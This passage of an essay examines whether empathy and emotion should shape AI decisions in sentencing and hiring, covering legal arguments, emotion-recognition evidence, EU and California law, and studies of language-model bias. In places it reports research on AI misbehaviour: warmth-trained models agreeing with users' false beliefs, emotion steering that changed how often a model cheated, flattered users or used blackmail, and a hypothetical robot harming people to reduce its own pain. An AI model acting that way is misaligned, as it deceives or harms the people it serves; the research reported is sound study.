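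The argument is meant to hold even if machines get better results than people by every measure. But it requires only that judges could themselves be judged, which is different from requiring that they feel. A judge with no sympathy for anybody would meet this condition because she could still be prosecuted for burglary, while a machine that felt deeply but had nothing to fear from the law would fail it. The argument therefore supports human judges in general, and supports empathic ones only if the thought of changing places with the person being judged makes people more humane.

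It also fits juries better than it fits the judges who pass most sentences. A federal judge could in theory commit burglary, but she has a secure salary and, if Kozinski is right, no experience of real poverty. Anatole France mocked this sort of equality in 1894 by praising the law for forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, gives the best reply. He accepts that a democracy needs role-reversible judgment while human beings do the judging, but argues that it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. Suppose one of those ends is to stop judges from imposing burdens that they would never accept themselves. The thought that she could be on trial herself may restrain a human judge who would otherwise favour people like her. A legislature could restrain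 an AI judge by setting the rules it applies, and the legislators would have to live under those rules too.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a verdict matters partly because one citizen gives it to another, so a fairer decision from an AI, which is not a citizen, would be no substitute. The disagreement is about whether people should value self-government for its results or for its own sake, and evidence about the quality of AI judgments won't resolve it.

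### A hearing from a person

Some legal systems already recognise something close to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

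In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) asks what could justify such a right. He describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody discovered the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and wider harm to society. He concludes that none of them supports such a right. He would usually prefer that people have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that they can enforce in court. Taylor's case fits his conclusion, since she needed an accurate check and a way to challenge it, and a careless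 official could have made the same mistake. Huq adds that people take part in every machine decision, if only by designing the system, so the demand for a human decision is about when they take part.

He applies his critique only to decisions that organisations make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, including hiring and the forecasts courts use in bail and sentencing. He leaves out many of the questions courts now settle at trial, and writes that machines are not yet suitable for decisions with an ethical component. He could therefore let a model forecast the burglar's chance of reoffending and still want a person to decide how much that forecast should count.

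In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry that people who decide with an algorithm's help will stop asking ethical questions. They accept that human decisions are often awful, but argue that using an algorithm shifts a decision towards whatever is easy to count. A court that has a recidivism score may debate how accurate it is and forget to ask how much recidivism should matter. They also argue that emotions contain judgments about what is valuable, and that algorithms, which feel nothing, cannot make the moral choices that decisions about people require.

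Their warning about what gets counted is persuasive. Their claim about moral choices applies better to a points system than to a language model, which can weigh the burglar's daughter's interests against the householder's and explain how it did so. Whether it should have the authority to do that is a separate question.

Keeping a person involved does not guarantee that she makes the decision. She may defer to the machine, although this is not inevitable. Solove and Matsumi describe an experiment in which giving participants the warnings about COMPAS that the *Loomis* court had required made no significant difference to their decisions. But the judge in Dane County agreed with the risk tool's recommendation only slightly more often after seeing it.

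Respect might instead require that a decision rest on the right kind of reasons. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could predict exactly what a good human judge would decide, because its answer would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Human judges sometimes fail that standard too. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy swayed the judges, but they left it out of their written reasons.

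The remaining argument for keeping human judges is that people want another person to understand them. Judge Jack Weinstein, whose approach Bandes describes, said that everyone who comes before a judge is "a human being and entitled to be treated with dignity", and that this often requires speaking face to face. A model could ask the burglar the same questions and take account of his answers. But if it has no experiences, it would decide his case without understanding what prison will be like for him. This argument calls for a judge who feels more clearly than the others do, and showing that a model makes fewer errors would not refute it.

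Error rates can still show how much harm comes from having a person hear and decide a case. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggest that New York could have jailed far fewer people before trial if a model had chosen whom to release. A man jailed because a judge misjudged him may not think her attention made up for the mistake.

A court could try to combine a human hearing with consistent sentencing. A model would recommend the sentence, and a judge would hear the burglar, explain the result and answer for it. But if she had no power to change the sentence, the hearing would be only for show, and he might find it more insulting than no hearing at all. She would need at least the power to reject the recommendation and give her reasons, which would bring back some of the inconsistency the model was meant to remove.

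### Do people think machine decisions are fair?

Some people object to machine decisions whatever the results. Huq quotes a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues in which "the very idea" of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair to some participants. That same year, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions and found far fewer.

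The job applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment reacted differently, and most of those who had the choice picked the AI interviewer. Perhaps their past experience with recruiters had given them low expectations. But human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so choosing the AI interviewer did not mean agreeing to let an AI decide whom to hire.

To find out what people dislike about an AI judge, researchers could describe the same sentencing hearing to several groups, varying whether a human or an AI decides and how often that judge gets cases right. If participants rated the human as fairer when both were equally accurate, fear of mistakes could not fully explain their preference. The researchers could then describe an AI judge that holds a proper hearing and gives clear reasons, to see whether the gap in ratings closes.

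### From the courtroom to the payroll office

The argument from knowledge applies to hiring at least as well as to sentencing, and an employer can test it by checking whether the extra facts predict performance. Mercy applies less well. Tasioulas mentions Kant's model of a creditor who may forgive a poor man's debt because the money is his. Even if a job is similarly the employer's to give, when she gives it to the payroll applicant out of pity, the loss falls partly on whoever would otherwise have got it, and that person had a claim to fair consideration. Equity is easier to defend, since ignoring a career gap can be a way of judging an applicant's ability correctly.

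The hiring manager has probably been turned down for jobs herself and may soon be looking for another, so she is far more likely to change places with the applicant than a judge is with a burglar. But the reason for requiring this reciprocity is weaker in hiring, because a private firm, unlike a court, does not govern people on behalf of their fellow citizens.

The right to a human decision may have more legal force in hiring than in criminal investigations, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers private employers but the GDPR does not apply to those investigations. The right's practical value depends on what the firm would do otherwise. A recruiter with tens of thousands of applications cannot give everyone a thoughtful hearing, and an applicant may prefer twenty minutes with a machine to thirty seconds of a tired person's attention.

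Solove and Matsumi raise one more possible loss, that of inconsistency itself, because they argue that a bias does less harm when it is inconsistent. The burglar is sentenced only once, but the payroll applicant can try several firms. Suppose she applies to three, and each has an interviewer with an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all three wrongly reject her is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the firms all use the same AI system, which also has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting her and scores her the same way each time, the chance of three wrong rejections is 30%. She would lose the variety of people who might judge her, whether or not any of them felt anything, and three AI systems that made different mistakes could restore most of that variety.

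## Does training a model to be empathic improve its decisions?

If decisions about people need a decision-maker who feels, one response is to build machines that feel. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that a capable AI system without anything like shared feeling would resemble a psychopath, who can work out what other people feel but doesn't care. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and co-author, has proposed a remedy, which Crable describes in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*

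Developers usually teach a model to predict people's emotions and respond with suitable sympathy. One objection is that human sociopaths learn to do the same, and it hardly stops them from hurting people. Damasio wants a system that acts "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed, as a first step, a system that would treat certain internal variables as its own health and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it.

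Such a system would respond only to the harms its designers had connected to those variables. Before it could sentence the burglar, they would have to decide how much a year of his imprisonment and the householder's fear should each upset the balance. Judges already disagree about those weights, and giving a machine something to lose does not resolve that disagreement.

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises two further objections. Building a robot that can suffer may amount to inflicting pain on it, and a robot that wants to reduce its own pain might try to remove the cause, which could include the people who came to it for empathy. In a court, the danger might be more ordinary, since a system that found distressing files painful would have a reason to skim them.

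### Can anyone be moral without sharing feelings?

The comparison with psychopaths assumes that they behave badly because they lack empathy. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, challenged this by comparing them with autistic people. She argued that both groups lack empathy but only psychopaths are amoral, so a lack of empathy cannot be what makes psychopaths amoral. Kennett thinks the difference is that many autistic people have a "reverence for reason", a concern to act on reasons that would apply to anybody, and that this is enough for morality.

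Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that autistic people and psychopaths lack different kinds of empathy. Autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy, but their affective empathy is largely intact. In one experiment, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did responded with emotion and comfort as often as other children. Psychopaths, by contrast, read people well but feel little for them.

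Even the claim about cognitive empathy may depend partly on whose perspective one takes. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) points out that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people, and this limitation is not usually treated as a defect in their moral agency.

If Bollard is right, Kennett has not found a group of people who are moral without affective empathy, but that doesn't prove morality requires it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the research on psychopaths is inconsistent, and some researchers attribute their behaviour to a general shortage of strong emotion, or to poor reasoning about their own interests. Psychopaths also have selfish aims that empathy might otherwise restrain, and it is not obvious that a model scoring job applications has such aims.

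Empathy may matter more for forming moral rules than for applying them. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, doubts that every moral judgment involves empathy, partly because people condemn acts such as tax evasion without a particular victim to feel for. But a child who shares the anger of several people who have been cheated may come to disapprove of cheating in general, and can then condemn the next case without feeling anything. A language model might likewise pick up rules from the writing of people whose empathy helped form those rules.

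On psychological tests, language models look more like the psychopaths Bollard describes than like the autistic people she describes. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 80% on a test of understanding emotions, compared with 71% for psychology students. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, while psychology undergraduates scored about 45. But the questionnaire relies on self-report, so a low score may mean only that the developer trained the model to deny having feelings.

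If models learn moral rules from human writing, they may also learn human favouritism.

### One child or millions, again

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models for the identifiable victim effect in ten experiments and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the first experiment, a model had to imagine that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and decide how many dollars to give to Save the Children. It read about either one named child or food shortages affecting millions.

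The models gave an average of $4.06 to the child and $3.79 to the millions, a standardised difference (*d*) of 0.22. This is about twice the average that Lee and Feeley found in people. Results varied widely between models, as a selection of them shows.

| Model | Named child | Millions | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
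| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

A *base* model has learned only to predict text, while an *instruction-tuned* model has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Raiyan concludes that this extra training amplifies the bias, perhaps because human raters reward answers that sound caring. His best evidence is the pair of Llama 3 70B models, where *d* rises from 0.47 in the base model to 1.38 in the instruction-tuned one.

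That rise is less impressive in dollars, since the gap grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. *d* is the gap divided by the spread of the answers, and most of its increase came from the tuned model giving more uniform answers. The dollar gap may understate how strongly the tuned model favoured the child, because it was already giving her the maximum. The only other pair of base and tuned models doesn't help settle the question, because the smaller tuned Llama gave everyone $5 and its base version often failed to produce a usable answer. It is plausible that training for human approval makes models more partial, but the evidence so far depends heavily on one comparison.

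Raiyan also asked models to reason before they answered, in different ways.

| Instruction | Named child | Millions | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Imagine the victims' suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Consider lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the models more partial. Raiyan suggests that each sentence builds on the sympathetic tone of the one before, though he did not analyse the reasoning to check. Telling the models to empathise made them more generous to everybody but also widened the gap. Only the utilitarian instruction removed the gap, mainly by raising what the millions received.

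This gives some support to *Computer says "No"* (2022), which argues that conversational AI should aim at Bloom's rational compassion instead of imitating human empathy. But an instruction to count lives per dollar nearly tells the model which answer to give. A court could not use a similar instruction, because judges have no agreed quantity to maximise.

Explaining the identifiable victim effect to the models made this bias worse, even though they could nearly always define it when Raiyan asked. They gave less to the millions and no less to the child, so the gap between the two amounts grew from 36 cents to 54.

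A more basic weakness is that, in nine of the ten experiments, Raiyan told every model that it was a participant in a study and should answer "as a person would". A model that favours the child may therefore be accurately imitating a human donor. It may also be repeating a result from its training data, since some of the prompts kept the name Rokia from the famous 2007 experiments. The effect also varied with the set-up, from a *d* of 0.14 in one experiment to more than 1 in another. No real money was involved, and several of the models already have successors. The results are good evidence that models can reproduce this human bias, but weaker evidence of how they would decide real cases.

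### Insiders and victims

Similar doubts apply to research on whether models empathise more with members of the group they are told to play. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told four openly available models to play a person of a particular race, nationality or religion. They gave each model a sentence such as "I felt sad when I received job rejections", identified the writer's group, and asked it to rate the strength of the writer's emotion from 0 to 100. They repeated this with 6,050 real experiences and every pairing of groups.

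The models generally predicted stronger feelings when the writer belonged to the group they were playing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of two models from the same family, the gap was 1.73 standard deviations for race and 2.40 for nationality. In the 70B version, it was 0.66 for race and 0.33 for nationality, with no reliable gap for religion. Size or training can therefore greatly reduce the bias.

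A gap of two standard deviations could be a small number of points out of 100, because these standard deviations measure the spread of average ratings across pairings of groups, which may be very narrow. The experiment shows that models have learned how empathy tends to depend on group membership. No employer would tell its software to answer as a white person, so this matters most if something else in a prompt leads a model to take a side.

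Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested for the *virtuous victim effect*, in which people think better of someone's character because somebody has wronged them. In one story, a student, Lucia, lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia does the same thing in both versions, but all five models rated her as more moral when the classmate broke it. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 in an earlier study of people.

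Liu changed the names and details of published stories so that models could not recall the originals. Raiyan's prompts lacked this precaution. The models did better than people on some other tests. For example, an expert witness's academic prestige influenced them less than it had influenced human jurors.

The study collected only about ten answers from each model to each version, and some models refused to answer the more serious cases. Liu also did not test whether a model that admires a victim would punish the offender more. If such a model would, a more empathic model might be harsher, as Bloom found with people who read about an atrocity.

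Models evidently learn human partiality from human writing, but how much of it appears depends on their training and the prompt. Developers cannot assume that more human-like feeling will make a model fairer.

### The cost of sounding warm

The experiment closest to a direct test of empathy training studied empathic tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. Before and after the training, they asked each model questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

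Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm model and the original grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model apologises for their sadness and agrees that it is.

To test whether any extra training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their general ability, with four of the five scoring about the same as before on a broad knowledge test. So the warm training seems to have changed how the models responded when the correct answer would disappoint someone.

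The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies used for training, so some of the others may have softened the facts along with the tone. But instructing a model to be warm, without any new training, had a similar though smaller and less consistent effect.

The experiment tested factual answers, so the 7.4 points are not an estimate for hiring or sentencing. It also trained models to sound caring, not to share or understand feelings. Still, it suggests a risk for an employer whose AI both interviews and scores applicants. If the payroll applicant, close to tears, gives a wrong answer about overtime pay, a warm interviewer might put her at ease and then mark the answer as correct. The employer could test for this by giving the same transcripts to warm and cold versions of the model and comparing their scores with how the applicants later performed.

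### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by *steering*. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with a trait, then add more of that pattern while the model runs. If empathy corresponded to one such pattern, a developer could increase a model's understanding of people this way.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how three open models expressed empathy when replying to people in distress. It divided expressed empathy into acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions. Steering a model toward any one of these increased it but also changed the others. In all three models, pushing the model to ask more questions made it acknowledge feelings less. Giving a model a persona also changed how much empathy it expressed, but almost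 none of the resulting internal change lay along the patterns for these three behaviors. Adjusting one setting is therefore unlikely to fix an unfair difference in empathy. Automated systems scored the replies, so people might not have noticed all of these changes.

Particular emotions can also influence a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the internal pattern that went with each emotion. The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed with the size of the dose.

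The researchers then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and scored each activity with the Elo system used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile". Steering also changed how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered users or used blackmail.

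Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns *functional emotions* and say that they do not imply any felt experience, so the finding does not affect Quinlan's objection to unfeeling judges. But a functional emotion can lead to a bad decision whether or not the model feels anything. If a grim file makes a model's "angry" pattern more active, the model might recommend a longer sentence for the same reason that a judge in Louisiana did when disappointed by a football result. The researchers did not ask the model to sentence anyone, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

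Emotion's influence on a decision may at least be easier to detect in a model than in a person, because researchers can run tests on a model that they couldn't run on the judges in the war crimes appeal. A court could give a model the same file with and without a victim's statement. If the statement lengthened the sentence, researchers could suppress the model's internal patterns for grief and anger and see whether the sentence got shorter again. If it did, that would suggest that emotion, and not just the information about harm, had made the difference. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, compares this kind of work to psychiatric monitoring and intervention.

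## Should AI systems read or predict people's feelings?

An AI system doesn't need emotions to work with people's feelings. An employer could use one to score how nervous an applicant looks. A court could use one to forecast how a prison sentence would affect a defendant's child, and either could use one to break bad news. *Affect-modelling* is a general name for any use of feelings in an AI system, so it covers all of these, but evidence for one use doesn't support the others.

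### Does a scowl mean anger?

Emotion-reading software depends on feelings producing recognisable facial expressions or tones of voice. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on faces and concluded that facial expressions do not reliably show what a person feels. On average, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

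An invented example shows how these two problems combine. Suppose a firm interviews 100 applicants, ten of whom are annoyed. Three of the ten (30%) scowl, and so do nine of the other 90 (10%), because they are thinking hard. Software that treats a scowl as annoyance will miss seven of the ten annoyed applicants and be wrong about nine of the twelve it flags.

Even actors don't make a standard face for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors' expressions were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise. Viewers also read the same face differently once they knew the scenario.

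The best counter-evidence comes from a large study in North America, Europe and Japan, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. It recorded people's reactions to 2,185 videos, and their expressions predicted with "remarkable accuracy" the average feeling each video produced. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, though many expressions in Japan were subtler and individuals varied a great deal.

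Averages can be accurate even when individual faces are not. Suppose the differences between videos contribute 1 unit of variance to people's expressions, and the differences between viewers of the same video contribute 9. If *n* people watch each video, the correlation between their average expression and the video's typical effect is:

**correlation = √(1 / (1 + 9/n))**

The correlation is 0.96 when the facial expressions of 100 viewers are averaged, but 0.32 for a single viewer. Some of the variation between viewers reflects real differences in what they felt, so a single face still provides some evidence. But an employer assessing an applicant has only that person's face to go on and cannot average over many people.

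Testing newer AI models on posed faces will not show whether they can read feelings. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) point out in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that research has traditionally relied on posed expressions, and has confused how accurately people read a feeling with how they respond to the look of a face. A model that labels a posed scowl "angry" has described how the face looks to other people, but the person in the photograph may not have been angry. A better test would be to film real job interviews, ask the applicants privately afterwards what they felt at particular moments, and compare their answers with the model's.

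An employer would also need to know whether the feeling matters for the job. Suppose a model's nervousness score correlates at 0.3 with applicants' real nervousness, and real nervousness correlates at −0.2 with later performance in payroll work. If the score is related to performance only through nervousness, its correlation with performance is 0.3 × −0.2, or −0.06. An employer who chose between two applicants by taking the one with the lower nervousness score would pick the better worker about 52% of the time.

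### How HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and helps employers sort them. The software once analyzed applicants' facial expressions. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue said its tools could measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes", and EPIC argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

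HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Fortune (2021) describes the decision as partly a response to criticism.

HireVue's explanation is about what faces add to words, so it doesn't show that faces contain no information. It also comes from the company's internal research, but the company had sold facial analysis for years and had an incentive to find that it worked, which makes its finding more credible. The software continued to assess applicants' speech and choice of words, according to WNKY's *Want a job?*, so its scores still needed to be tested for validity and fairness.

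### Can anyone see remorse?

Judges read defendants' faces and often give shorter sentences to those who seem sorry. Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 judges for *So You're Sorry?* and found that some behaviour suggested remorse to one judge and a lack of it to another. If a defendant stares at the floor, his sentence may depend on whether the judge sees shame or sullenness.

Research on lying gives little reason to think that judges can tell real remorse from a performance. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment, and found that participants were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Remorse is harder to study than lying because nobody can check who is sorry. Susan Bandes, who defends judicial empathy, has argued that there is no good evidence that people can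 read remorse from demeanour.

A machine would face the same problem as soon as its developers looked for training examples. If they used judges' opinions of who was remorseful, it would learn to copy the judges, including their mistakes. If they used defendants' own accounts, they would find that almost everyone awaiting sentence claims to be sorry. If they used later arrests, they would build a risk assessment tool that predicts rearrest from faces. Rearrest is a poor measure of remorse, because some people who are truly sorry reoffend due to an addiction, and some who feel no remorse are never caught again.

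Courts can instead look at what the defendant has done. The burglar may have returned the stolen goods before the police found him, or started treatment for his drinking. Even if he did this only to impress the judge, the householder has her property back. A court would need to allow for what each defendant could afford, since otherwise rich defendants could pay to appear more remorseful.

### What European law bans

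The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion-reading AI more tightly at work and in education than elsewhere. Article 5(1)(f) bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" in those two areas, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it have applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission published guidelines explaining the ban in February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding. The Commission interprets the ban as covering job applicants as well as employees, but only when a system infers emotion from *biometric data*, which is data about someone's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm.

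| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Reading an applicant's emotions from face or voice | Banned |
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger from their voices | Banned |
| Monitoring staff for burnout or depression | Banned, despite the medical exception |
| Measuring stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals | Allowed if necessary for safety, but not for rating performance |
| Helping an autistic employee to understand colleagues' emotions | Allowed under the medical exception |
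| Detecting a pilot's fatigue | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Inferring emotion from the content of a written text | Outside the ban, because the text is not biometric data |
| Tracking customers' anger from their voices | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

The ban also doesn't cover recording that an applicant smiled, but it does cover concluding that she is happy. The medical exception covers treatment only if it uses certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property. An employer that relies on either exception must limit the system to what is strictly necessary and may not use the data for any other purpose.

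The Commission says the ban covers intentions as well as emotions, but as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out, Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. It is therefore uncertain whether the ban applies to software that predicts from an employee's face on video calls that she is about to resign. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that can infer emotions but has another main purpose, such as transcribing meetings.

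The exclusion of text leaves a larger gap. An employer may not use AI to infer from the payroll applicant's trembling voice that she is anxious. But the ban does not seem to apply if a language model infers the same thing from a transcript of the interview, even though the effect on her could be identical.

Data protection law may still apply. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, which the Forum describes, the Hungarian regulator ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. It stressed that employees were vulnerable because they worked under the bank's authority.

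Outside work and education, the AI Act generally classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, and requires whoever uses the system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. Software that a court used to score the burglar's remorse from his face would probably count as high-risk. A separate ban might apply if the software predicted his future crimes solely from his personality traits.

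Several respondents to a 2025 consultation wanted to extend the emotion-reading ban to sensitive areas such as migration. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found no immediate need for this, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people, but flagged the area for further consideration. Those rules were not yet in force, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that a July 2026 amendment then postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as biometrics and employment.

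A California law, AB 1883, also bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 as part of a package described in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections (2026)*. According to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026), a surveillance tool can be any system that collects employees' communications or behaviour by means other than direct observation. That definition appears to cover emotion inferred from an employee's emails, which the European ban leaves out. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and courts can also award punitive damages.

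### Counting the burglar's daughter

A court can take account of feelings without reading anyone's face. If a burglar goes to prison, his daughter may lose her home, and a judge can predict this by knowing who looks after her. Burglary guidelines in England and Wales treat being the sole or primary carer for a dependent relative as a reason for a lower sentence, but let the judge decide how much lower.

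A more explicit rule would separate the forecast from the value judgement. Suppose the burglar's crime and criminal record warrant 24 months in prison. Records of similar families suggest a 60% chance that his daughter will go into care if he is imprisoned, and a 10% chance if he is not. Prison therefore raises the chance by *p* = 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

The court also needs a weight, *w*, for how much a month in care counts compared with a month in prison. Suppose the legislature has set *w* at 0.5, so that two months in care count as much as one month in prison. If the girl would stay in care for as long as her father was away, the court could keep the total hardship at the 24-month level:

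**months served × (1 + w × p) = 24**

The burglar would then serve 24 / 1.25, or about 19 months. Other forecasts and weights give different results.

| Weight on a month in care | Prison adds no risk of care | Adds 20 points | Adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 21.8 months | 19.2 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 20 months | 16 months |

The table helps show why one judge might choose 24 months and another 16. They may disagree about what will happen to the girl, which better records could help settle, or about how much her welfare should count, which is a moral and political question. An AI system could predict what will happen to her, but someone the public can hold responsible should decide how much her welfare counts.

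Following this rule differs from being moved by the girl's story because every father in the same position gets the same reduction. A father whose child would be in care anyway gets no reduction, however sad the child's situation, because prison would not cause the harm. Applying the rule takes only cognitive empathy.

One objection is that a burglar without children would serve nearly five months longer for the same crime, which is unfair if a sentence should reflect only what the offender deserves. The best reply is that the reduction is for the sake of the child, who has done nothing wrong, and is not a reward for being a father. People who reject that reply can set the weight at zero, and the rule at least makes that choice explicit.

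The forecast could also be wrong. Selective labels are a problem here too, since judges may already have spared the parents with the most fragile families. Social workers may also take poor children into care more readily, in which case the forecast would partly reflect the social workers' habits. And the formula treats every month in prison as equally harmful. If the girl loses her home and school in the first week, releasing her father five months early will not restore them. The judge would do better to consider a sentence that keeps him out of prison.

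In hiring, predicting feelings is more useful for designing the interview than for choosing between applicants. An employer that expects people returning from a career break to be nervous could send everyone the questions in advance. That might help the payroll applicant show what she can do, without anyone measuring her anxiety or giving her extra points for it.

### A right to empathy

People may also want someone to listen to them and explain the result with care. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, considers this problem for government decisions such as those on disability benefits. In one US Social Security office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the judge. Coglianese expects automation to make agencies' decisions more accurate and consistent, but he worries that an automated government could have even less feeling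 than existing bureaucracies do.

Coglianese thinks American law does little to prevent this. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that how much of a hearing the government owes someone depends on three things: the private interest at stake, how much a further procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost. An accurate and cheap automated system does well on that test even if nobody listens to the claimant. Coglianese argues that hearings have value beyond accuracy, and that they may not be very good at producing accurate decisions.

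He rejects a right to a human decision because it would preserve human error and because human decisions are not always empathic. Instead, he suggests that courts consider "a right to human empathy". A machine could decide the claim, and staff freed from paperwork could spend their time hearing and helping the people affected. There is a lot of room for this, since federal employees spend only 2% of their time communicating with customers and others outside their agencies, according to a report he quotes.

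An official who can only listen would be of little use, like a judge who explains a sentence she cannot change. If the system has confused a claimant with someone else, the official would need the power to correct the facts and have the system decide again. This power is narrower than being able to override the result out of sympathy, so it need not bring back the inconsistency that Coglianese wants to remove.

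It is less clear whether the listener has to be human. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which over 6,000 participants received AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. Participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

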